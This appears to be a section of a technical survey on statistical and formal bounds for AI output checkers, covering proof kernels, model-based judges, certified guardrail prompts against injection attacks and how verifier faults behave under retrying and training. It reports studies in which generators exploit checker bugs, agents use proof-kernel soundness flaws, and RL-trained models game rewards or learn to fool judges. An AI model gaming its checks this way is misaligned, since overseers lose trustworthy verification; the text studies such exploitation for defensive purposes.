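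### Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a safety system with two components, or channels, such as two that can each shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand (an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down). Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none.

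They describe the two channels with two different kinds of probability:

- Channel A has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Testing can estimate this.
- Channel B has a probability of imperfection, the chance that it contains any fault that would ever make it fail. One way to picture this is to imagine many channels that equally careful teams built in the same way, and to ask what share of them would have a fault.

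For AI outputs, channel A is the generator, a demand is a task, and A fails when its output is wrong. Channel B is the exact verifier, which fails when it accepts a wrong output. A wrong output gets through only if both fail. Call the first probability P and the second Q. The bound takes four steps:

1. If the verifier is perfect, no wrong output gets through. Only the case of an imperfect verifier matters, and that has probability Q.
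2. Assume the worst about an imperfect verifier, that it accepts every wrong output.
3. The probability that a wrong output gets through is then at most Q multiplied by the probability that the generator is wrong, given that the verifier is imperfect.
4. If a fault in the verifier makes the generator no more likely to be wrong, that second factor is simply P. The bound is P × Q.

If the generator is wrong on one task in a thousand (10⁻³) and the verifier has a 1% chance of being faulty (10⁻²), the chance that a task ends with an accepted wrong output is at most one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). This is a share of all tasks, like pb in the first section's table. The residual error is about the same if the verifier accepts nearly all correct outputs.

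Multiplying the error rates of two fallible checkers like this is usually a mistake. Suppose two kernels each accept one invalid proof in a thousand. Both will accept the same invalid proof one time in a million only if their errors are independent, but an unusual proof may well cause both to fail. Imperfection avoids this problem because it doesn't vary from task to task. The verifier either has a fault or does not, and with an ordinary generator this doesn't affect which tasks the generator gets wrong.

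The calculation treats P and Q as known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and doubts about one may be correlated with doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby recognised this and proposed a more cautious bound that needs a third estimate. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, 2013) argues that the dependence between the assessor's beliefs about P and Q is difficult to estimate, and derives safer but weaker bounds that do not require it.

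For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers did careful work, with P = 0.0001 and Q = 0.001, and a 10% chance that they did poor work, with P = 0.0091 and Q = 0.091. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of P × Q is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is about eight times the product of the averages, because P and Q are large together. If the assessor knows only the two averages, the average of P × Q could be as high as 10⁻³, in which case the verifier would add nothing to the guarantee.

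The Riemann hypothesis check has one possible source of such dependence. Claude helped find the proof and also wrote con-leche, so a doubt about Claude's mathematical code applies to both. The other kernels reduce this concern, as does a separate kernel's check of con-leche's soundness proof.

### A generator that searches for bugs

Step 4 of the bound fails if the generator searches for faults in the verifier. Suppose a generator keeps trying proofs until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier is perfect, the generator ends with a correct proof or no proof, but if the verifier has a fault, the generator may find it and return a false proof. The fault therefore makes the generator more likely to be wrong, and the verifier accepts the resulting errors.

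The error rate P measured on ordinary tasks no longer helps to bound the risk. Suppose the chance of a fault is still 1%, and a generator faced with a faulty verifier finds and uses the fault on half of its tasks. The probability of an accepted wrong output is then 0.5 × 10⁻², or one in 200, which is 500 times the earlier bound. If the generator uses the fault on every task, the probability rises to Q, which is 1%. A soundness bug of the kind found in 2026 makes this a realistic possibility, since a generator with a proof of False can reuse it to prove any theorem.

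The 1% is also hard to defend for an unverified kernel. Lean's notes from August and September together describe eight definite soundness bugs, so anyone who had given the official kernel a 99% chance of being perfect in early July would have been wrong.

As with test suites, training that rewards acceptance could encourage such a search even if nobody intends it. There is little evidence so far that AI systems exploit proof checkers in this way. Breitner writes that he has not seen an agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless someone had asked it to, and that the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. But the OpenAI agent's two exploits show that an agent can exploit a fault it knows about, so it would be unwise to base a guarantee on generators never doing so.

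Using more kernels reduces the risk, but shared faults limit the reduction. If three kernels each have a 1% chance of a fault and the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three are faulty is one in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance of a fault that all three share, perhaps because two are ports of the third or because Lean's logic itself has a flaw, the chance that all three are faulty rises to about one in a thousand. Adding more kernels with the same weakness would not lower it. Con-leche's soundness proof helps guard against shared faults because it covers the logic as well as the code.

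### Whether an exact verifier needs an error bound after all

A residual error rate is the wrong way to express the doubt an exact verifier leaves, because all the outputs share a single doubt, whether the trusted base has a fault that a wrong output could use. In the example with P = 10⁻³ and Q = 10⁻², the bound allows an average of 0.1 accepted wrong outputs if the generator attempts 10,000 tasks. With a model-based judge, that average might mean an occasional mistake. With the exact verifier, it means a 99% chance that no wrong output gets through and a 1% chance that up to about ten do. If the generator searches for faults, the 1% case could involve all 10,000 outputs.

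Sampling accepted outputs does not measure how likely the checker itself is to have a fault. In early July 2026, someone could have drawn thousands of ordinary Lean proofs, compared them with the published mathematics and found no false theorem. The sample would have supported a low error rate for such proofs, but it would have provided almost no evidence about the Collatz bug, which required a definition that no ordinary proof contains.

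Other evidence bears on the probability that the checker is imperfect: deliberate attempts to break the kernel, separately written kernels, a soundness proof for the checker and a short list of axioms. None of these gives a precise figure. A user who relies on an exact verifier can still report which kernels, in which versions, accepted the proof and which axioms the proof uses. This is more informative than an invented percentage.

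Exact verifiers also have an advantage when someone finds a fault, because users who kept the proofs can recheck them all on a repaired kernel. Any proof that relied on the fault will then fail, and any proof that passes no longer depends on the faulty code.

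## Statistical bounds on the errors of a model-based checker

Sampling suits a checker that makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate, though it is of little use for a proof kernel. The direct method is to run the checker on outputs known to be wrong and count how many it accepts. If it accepts 15 out of 300, the estimated false accept rate b is 5%. Another 300 wrong outputs might have produced 20 acceptances, so a bound on b has to allow for sampling variation.

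### Binomial limits and the rule of three

If the wrong outputs are independent random draws, the number that the checker accepts follows a binomial distribution. The standard upper limit on b, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, is the value at which a count at or below the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this limit "exact", in a sense unrelated to exact verifiers, because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation.

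If the checker accepts none of the n wrong outputs, setting the probability of that result, (1 − b)ⁿ, to 0.05 gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| False accepts among 300 wrong outputs | Estimate of b | 95% upper limit on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |

To show with 95% confidence that b is below one in a million, a tester would need to run the checker on about three million wrong outputs and find no false accepts. Freivalds' matrix check achieves a limit of that size with 20 random vectors and no labelled data, because its error bound is proved mathematically.

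The only randomness in this guarantee is in which wrong outputs were sampled. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated a limit, at least 95% of them would get a limit no lower than the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that any particular output is correct. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right and that the sample comes from the same population as the wrong outputs the checker will receive in use, so it may not hold for a new generator.

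### From the false accept rate to the residual error

The residual error formula from the first section, pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)), increases with each of its three inputs, so an upper limit on b, together with known values or upper limits for p and a, gives an upper limit on the residual error. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong before checking (p) and the checker rejects 2% of correct ones (a). The residual error is then at most 0.11% if b is at most 1.0%, and at most 0.85% if b is at most 7.6%.

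Usually p and a come from samples too, so their limits may also fail. Three 95% limits have at least an 85% chance of all holding. To have 95% confidence in the result, a tester can calculate each limit at 98.3% confidence. With no false accepts in 300 trials, this raises the upper limit on the false-accept rate from 1.0% to 1.4%.

A tester can avoid the formula by labelling a random sample of accepted outputs and counting the wrong ones. The binomial limit then applies directly to the residual error, so the tester doesn't need p or a. When a tenth of outputs are wrong, the two methods take roughly the same amount of labelling. A limit of 0.11% requires about 2,650 accepted outputs with no error among them, while the first method requires 300 wrong outputs, and finding those means labelling about 3,000 outputs. The first method takes less labelling only if wrong outputs are already available,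 for instance because people planted errors, and planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

### Correcting the count of an imperfect judge

Developers also use a judge to estimate how often a generator is wrong, because a judge can label 10,000 outputs in the time it takes people to label a few. The first section showed how to calculate p, the share of outputs that are wrong, from the share that the judge flags. Let T be the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags (1 − b in the earlier notation) and F the share of correct outputs that it flags (a). The correction is then:

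true rate p = (flagged rate − F) / (T − F)

If a judge flags 8% of all outputs, including T = 90% of the wrong ones and F = 5% of the correct ones, the true error rate is (8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 35 are wrong. The judge flags 32 of these and 48 of the 965 correct outputs, so most of its flags are false alarms. If the developer discards everything the judge flags, about 3.5 wrong outputs remain among 920, a residual error rate of 0.38%.

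When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on F. Suppose the 5% estimate of F came from a judge that flagged 5 out of 100 correct outputs. The 95% range for F is 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected error rate is 7.2% if F is 1.6% and negative if F is 11.3%, so the data are compatible with anything from no errors to twice the estimated error rate. Running the judge on more outputs would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

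### A test that allows for uncertainty about the judge

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a hypothesis test. The developer sets a limit L on the model's failure rate and assumes that the model is over the limit unless the data show otherwise. Two sets of outputs are needed: a small one with human labels and a much larger one, of size N, that only the judge labels. The test has three steps:

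1. Run the judge on the human-labelled set, which contains n₁ wrong and n₀ correct outputs, and estimate T and F.
2. Calculate the flagged rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce, which is M = LT + (1 − L)F.
3. Certify the model only if the judge's flagged rate on the large set is below M by a sufficient margin.

For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, the margin is

1.645 × √( M(1 − M)/N + L²T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/n₀ )

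The first term under the root covers sampling error in the large set, and the other two cover the uncertainty in T and F. For example, if L = 10%, T = 90% and F = 5%, with 10,000 judge labels, then M is 13.5%. If T and F were known exactly, the model would pass with a flagged rate below 12.9%. If T and F are estimated from 500 human labels, 50 of them for wrong outputs, the cutoff falls to 11.7%. With 100 human labels in the same proportions, it is 9.7%.

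The 5% is the chance of certifying a model that is at or over the limit, across repeated draws of both sets. Both sets must be independent random samples from the same population, with correct human labels. The theorem limits this risk to 5% plus a term of unspecified size that shrinks as the samples grow, although the paper's abstract calls the guarantee "finite-sample". Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision with very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits in those cases.

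One of their examples shows how the approximation can mislead. A classifier of offensive language had a true error rate of 41%, above the limit of 30%. Among 25 human-labelled items, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors and 9 of its 17 correct decisions, so the estimates were T = 100% and F = 53%. On the large set, the judge flagged 44.7% of items, which was just low enough for the test to certify the classifier. A test that used only the 25 human labels did not certify it.

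These figures contained two warning signs. First, the flagged rate was lower than F, so the correction formula gives a true error rate of −17%, which is impossible. Second, T(1 − T) is zero when T is estimated at 100%, so the margin included no uncertainty about T, even though the estimate came from only eight items. The Clopper–Pearson method would have given a lower bound of 69% for T. A single unlucky sample does not refute a guarantee that allows for some, but a developer who gets a negative corrected rate should collect more labels before certifying anything.

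In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, wrong certifications stayed within the 5% level. The methods differed in how often they failed to certify a model that was under the limit. With a good judge, the new test failed less often than a test on the human labels alone, and with a poor judge it failed more often. For large samples, the judge helps if and only if

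(T − F)² > [ L²T(1 − T)/p + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

where p is the model's true failure rate. Take the judge with T = 90% and F = 5% again, for which the left side is 0.72. If the limit is 25% and the model fails 15% of the time, the right side is 0.54, so the judge is worth using. If the limit is 10% and the model fails 3.5% of the time, the right side is 1.94, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge and test the human labels directly. A fairly good judge can thus be useless for certifying a model that rarely fails, which is the case that matters most for safety.

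Prediction-powered inference, an older method, usually certified more of the acceptable models. Its simplest form takes the failure rate in the human-labelled set, then adds the judge's flag rate on the large set minus its flag rate on the human-labelled set. The method never estimates T and F separately. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power to learn what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps a developer choose between judges. That choice needs separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration set invalidates the 5% guarantee.

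### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that is wrong too often overall may still be reliable on the cases where it is confident. In risk control by abstention, the developer gives each verdict an uncertainty score and issues only those that score below a threshold, leaving the rest to people or another system. The developer chooses the threshold on a calibration set of labelled cases so that the error rate stays below a target.

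Conformal risk control is one way to choose the threshold at which the judge issues a verdict instead of abstaining. The developer counts a loss whenever the judge issues a wrong verdict, and none when it abstains. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the developer loosens the threshold as far as possible while keeping (wrong verdicts issued + 1)/1,001 at or below 5%, which allows 49 wrong verdicts. The chance that the next case receives a wrong verdict is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. The method has no separate confidence level, so an unlucky calibration set can lead to a threshold with a higher error rate. The 5% limit applies to all cases, including abstentions, so if the judge issues verdicts on only 60% of them, up to 8.3% of the issued verdicts may be wrong.

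Learn then Test gives a guarantee with a confidence level. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it approves only thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis using the calibration data. Testing more candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method corrects for their number. If a developer calculates a 95% limit for each of 20 candidates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by 20, so each limit needs 99.75% confidence. Showing that a false accept rate is below 1% then requires about 600 wrong outputs with no false accepts, twice as many as for a single candidate.

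*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies risk control to judges that decide whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. The system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities the judge gives to "True" and "False", and the score is highest when they are equal. If the score is above a first threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new score is above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

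For any pair of thresholds, the calibration set shows how many verdicts the judge would issue and how many would be wrong. If it issued 400 and 60 were wrong, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate would be about 18%, which meets a target of 20%. The system uses the pair that yields the most verdicts while meeting the target.

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, split at random 100 times into calibration and test halves. The table gives the share of answers that received a verdict at a target of 20% when Qwen3-8B both answered the questions and judged the answers.

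| Dataset | Without web search | With web search | With web search, corrected for choosing the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

Average error rates on the test halves stayed at or below the target for all the judges, including the weakest, which abstained more often. The increase in verdicts issued came mainly from the new evidence, since asking the judge to review its own verdict without a search raised the share on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%. The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because with web search this judge was wrong on only 16% of TriviaQA answers and 12% of PopQA answers even without abstaining. At a target of 5%, it issued verdicts on 12% of TriviaQA answers and almost none elsewhere.

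The last column of the table matters because the proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main results choose them from the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration cases, there can be up to a million pairs of thresholds. Badshah and colleagues also report a version with a Bonferroni correction for all of these pairs, and only that version has the full guarantee. The correction reduces the share on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. They argue that it is far too strict, since neighbouring thresholds select almost the same answers, and that the uncorrected version controlled errors in practice. They are probably right that it is too strict, but only experiments support the 82% result. Fixing a small grid of thresholds beforehand would leave fewer pairs to correct for.

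In the corrected version, the 95% is the probability, over random draws of the calibration sample, that the resulting thresholds have a true error rate within the target. This guarantee requires new cases to come from the same population as the sample and the search engine to return evidence of similar quality. It also assumes that the labels are correct, and in the main experiments another language model produced them by deciding whether each answer matched the reference.

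The rate this method controls also differs from the residual error because it counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, as a share of all issued verdicts. Suppose a judge issues 1,000 verdicts, 400 of them approvals, and 180 of the verdicts (18%) are wrong. If all 180 were approvals, 45% of the approved answers would be wrong. To bound the residual error, a developer should calibrate on approvals alone.

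### Certifying a judge's prompt at temperature zero

Many commercial models return only a verdict, without the probabilities needed to calculate an uncertainty score, so a developer can change the judge's behaviour only through its prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, search for a prompt that lets through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate (the judge's false accept rate) below a target. The judge answers BLOCK or ALLOW, and the program treats any answer it cannot parse as ALLOW, so a garbled reply to an attack counts as a miss.

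In the simpler procedure, CPS, an automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts using only training data. The judge runs each prompt on a separate certification set, and CPS calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit on each prompt's missed-attack rate. CPS divides the permitted 10% failure probability equally among the 20 prompts, so each limit has 99.5% confidence. Among the prompts with limits below the target, CPS picks the one that passes the most harmless examples.

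A smaller certification set makes the test stricter. For Deepset, a collection of direct attacks on chatbots, the set contained 149 attacks, and a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) to be certified at a target of 10%. For BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents, the set contained 903 attacks, and a prompt could miss about 7.4% of them. CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and target.

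The second procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. Unrestricted use of these results would invalidate the limits, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the certification set. CRISP restricts how much information from that set reaches the search. It first calculates a limit on the training data and goes no further if that limit exceeds the target. Otherwise, it either confirms that the training limit was cautious enough or gives a rounded estimate from the certification set. Both responses use up part of the permitted failure probability, but rounded estimates use more, and the search must stop once no valid estimate remains. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations.

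With GPT-4o mini as the judge on BIPIA, the original prompt missed 60% of the attacks in the test set and passed 90% of the harmless documents. With a target miss rate of 10%, the CPS prompt missed 6% of attacks and passed 84% of harmless documents, while the CRISP prompt missed 2% and passed only 58%. With a target of 20%, both prompts passed 86% of harmless documents; CPS missed 12% of attacks and CRISP missed 11%. Jawad and colleagues also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA at targets of 20% and 30%. It certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts stayed within the target on the test data. Because the splits reuse one pool of examples, this confirms the method only for BIPIA, not for attacks in general.

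The judge runs at temperature zero, so the only randomness the certificate covers is in which attacks are in the certification set. The 90% is the probability of drawing a set for which every certified prompt has a true missed-attack rate within the target. This assumes that the attacks in use come from the same distribution as the certification set, so it does not cover an attacker who rewords a blocked attack until it passes.

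A certified missed-attack rate of 10% to 30% is very weak compared with the proved limits in earlier sections. The method could certify lower rates with more data, but at 99.5% confidence per prompt, a limit of 1% would take about 530 attacks without a miss, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 5,300. The judge would also have to miss almost none of them.

### Checking part of a long output

The guarantees above treat each output as either right or wrong as a whole. But a long report may contain dozens of claims, and a reviewer may have time to check only a few. If the report has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks c claims at random, the report passes when the sample contains no false claims. The probability that it passes is the number of ways to choose c claims from the n − f true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose c claims from all n.

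*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a report with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who checks 5 randomly chosen claims. The chance that the reviewer misses both false claims and passes the report is (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or about 76%. To bring that below 5%, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40 claims.

The probability that a passing report has no false claims also depends on how common faulty reports are. Suppose half of all reports have two false claims and the other half have none. If a report of 40 claims passes a check of 5 of them, the probability that it has no false claims rises only from 50% to 57%. It would rise to 82% for a report of 10 claims and to 53% for one of 80. Adding true statements to a faulty report therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence. To reach 80%, a reviewer would need to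 check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Errors are easier to find when their number grows with the length of the report. If a fifth of the claims in a faulty report of 80 are false, a pass on 5 claims raises the probability to about 76%.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by simulation, using claims from two fact-checking datasets. They used the datasets' labels in place of a reviewer's judgments, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic. Only the choice of claims is random in the 76% calculation, which requires that the choice be uniform and that the reviewer judge each claim correctly. The 57% is the probability that a particular report is free of errors. It requires an assumption about how many reports are faulty and how many false claims those contain, and, like the 76%, it is not a confidence level.

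If a model does the checking, its errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose the judge with T = 90% and F = 5% makes independent mistakes on different claims. A report of 40 true claims would pass a check of 5 of them only 77% of the time, because of false alarms. If 2 of the 40 claims were false, the report would pass 61% of the time.

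## Why a measured error rate can fail in use

The bounds in the previous section hold in use only if the wrong outputs the checker receives resemble those in the calibration sample and the labels on that sample are right. Retrying, training and replacing the generator all change which wrong outputs reach the checker, so a measured false accept rate can become wrong even if the checker hasn't changed.

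### Retrying until the checker accepts

Suppose a generator cannot solve a task, and the checker accepts each wrong attempt with probability 1%. If attempts are independent and the system retries until one passes, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, within 100 tries and 95% within 300. With no limit on retries, a wrong acceptance is certain. Every accepted answer to that task is wrong, even though the checker's false accept rate is still 1%.

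Retrying until a verifier accepts an answer may not let a weak model match a strong one, although many researchers in 2024 hoped it would. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether programs were correct. On a given task, more tries do not change the share of passing programs that are wrong, so that share limits the accuracy that retrying can reach. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying. This was often true when the strong model was GPT-4o.

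Stroebl and colleagues then scored each accepted correct program as 1 and each task without an accepted program as 0, and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong program. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Wrong acceptances became more common with more tries, as in the first section's example of easy and hard tasks. The increase was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers could not explain this difference.

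Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. For one task, let s be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and r the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If attempts are independent, the probability of ending with a correct accepted output within N tries is

(1 − r) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but retrying has no effect on the first. Retrying also helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some tasks are harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark on 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

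Raising the score required to pass makes a scoring checker stricter. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Dorner and colleagues of how much this helps. With many retries, accuracy depends on how the checker behaves at very strict thresholds, where it accepts almost no wrong answers, and this behavior cannot be predicted from experiments with few retries. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how well the generator covers the good answers.

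The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and return no answer if the checker accepts none of them. Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 tasks. It cannot solve 100 of them, and it solves each of the others on 80% of attempts. The checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones.

| Limit on tries | Tasks with a correct accepted output | Tasks with a wrong accepted output | Residual error |
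|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 2.8 | 0.39% |
| 4 | 896 | 6.2 | 0.68% |
| 10 | 898 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 898 | 66 | 6.8% |
| None | 898 | 102 | 10.2% |

Nearly all the benefit comes within four tries, and four is also the best limit here if a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

If the generator gets at most N tries at a task, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most N times the false accept rate for that task. The average rate across tasks is not enough, because the generator may keep giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts every time. It is safer to test the whole retry loop by labeling a random sample of its final outputs, since a binomial bound on that sample already includes the effect of retrying.

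### Training against the checker

Reinforcement learning searches more thoroughly than retrying does, because the generator changes in response to the verdicts. The harm depends largely on whether the generator can learn to trigger the checker's errors.

Random errors usually do limited damage. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones at random, correct answers still earn more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the direction of learning depends on the difference between these two rates, here 50 percentage points. If the difference is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. If it is zero, the AI model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the AI model worse.

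Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

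Errors that the generator can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added chosen faults to a rule-based checker and used it to train models on arithmetic tasks. Since they knew the right answers, they could compare the reward with true accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the correct checker solved 85.6% of tasks on the first attempt. When the checker also accepted wrong responses that contained the word "python", the model solved only 0.6%. A fault triggered by a particular opening word left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because the trigger gave too little advantage over trying to solve the task.

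A small calibration sample can miss such a fault. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every thousand wrong outputs before training. A sample of 300 wrong outputs has a 74% chance of containing no triggers. If it contains none and the checker makes no other mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the checker's false accept rate is 1.0%. That limit is correct for the untrained generator, but if the generator learns during training to use the trigger in every response, the false accept rate rises to 100%. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's overall error rate does not reliably predict the outcome of training. They also caution that the faults they studied were artificial, and that real verifiers may have several that interact.

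Faults that nobody planted have also derailed training. Gupta and Joshi describe two collapses and one case in which progress stalled:

- Zhao and colleagues used a language model judge that stock opening phrases could mislead. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were one such phrase.
- Li, Wu and Liu repeated training on MATH ten times with a judge that answered yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly into responses with no content, within about 170 training steps.
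- Helff and colleagues used a deterministic checker for logic puzzles that tested only part of what they wanted. From about step 250, true performance stalled while the reward kept rising.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a verifier's accuracy in classifying answers does not necessarily show how well it resists exploitation in training, so better accuracy on a fixed test set may not prevent exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the paper's experiments, a model fine-tuned to write out its judgement was exploited, while one that only classified answers was not.

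Not every persistent error leads to collapse. In Zhang's study of weak Python test suites, the faulty tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new tasks essentially unchanged, and false accepts did not increase over 800 steps. For collapse to occur, the generator has to be able to find the fault and gain from it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

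Developers can detect exploitation with a held-out checker, which they use neither for training nor for choosing between models. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, the generator is probably exploiting the training checker. The held-out checker provides an independent measurement only if its weaknesses differ from those of the training checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure its true quality. A checker also stops being held out once developers use its scores to select models, so Lu requires fresh evaluations for each selection. Lu also requires a separate allowance for differences between the evaluation and actual use.

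Repairing the checker helps only partly. Li and colleagues retrained their judge on the triggers they had found, which prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A new search then found triggers that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. They had to do this on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

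### A stronger generator makes different mistakes

Replacing the generator can change a verifier's false accept rate even if nobody trains the new generator against that verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as verifiers on answers from 15 generators. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which had no answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the generator grew stronger, so its false accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. The trend also held with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two other prompts.

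This is probably because strong generators no longer make obvious mistakes, so their remaining wrong answers are more plausible. The same happens with fixed tests. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, again using the extended tests as ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues report more false positives from weaker models, but stronger models can still have higher false accept rates. Their figure is the residual error, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, its residual error is 12%. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs,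 its residual error is only 3.3%.

Using the old rate for the new generator can greatly understate the residual error. Suppose the verifier in Zhou and colleagues' study never rejects correct answers, and the new generator is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 questions. The verifier rejects 17% of the wrong answers, or 340. A developer who still assumes it rejects 68% would conclude that the generator made only 500 mistakes and that 160 of them got through, a residual error of 1.7%. In fact, 1,660 got through and the residual error is 17%. Monitoring the rejection rate would not reveal the mistake, because the fall in rejections would look like an improvement in the generator.

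Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier's errors again whenever the generator changes. New prompts, tools or kinds of task can have the same effect as a new model, so they also require a new measurement. During training the generator changes continuously, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training. This evidence doesn't support a fixed interval between measurements. With monthly checks, a new model could be in use for weeks before the errors were measured again, but continuously labelling a small random sample can reveal unannounced changes.

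Recalibration can remove much of the problem for verifiers that give scores, but not for pass-or-fail test suites, which have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce.

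Recalibration also requires more labelling as generators improve. To find 300 wrong outputs, people have to label about 1,500 outputs if 20% are wrong, but 15,000 if 2% are. Labelling accepted outputs directly, as described in the previous section, avoids this search.

### Judges that share mistakes

Developers often ask several judges to vote, assuming they will make different mistakes. *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026, cited by Gupta and Joshi) found that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula, n votes with an average correlation c are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes, so nine votes are equivalent to two if c is about 0.44.

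When judges share errors, a majority vote can be much less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose each of nine judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts a wrong answer only 0.09% of the time. Iyengar models shared errors by giving each answer its own probability of approval, drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, with a correlation of 0.44, a majority accepts a wrong answer about 7.5% of the time, which is hardly better than one judge.

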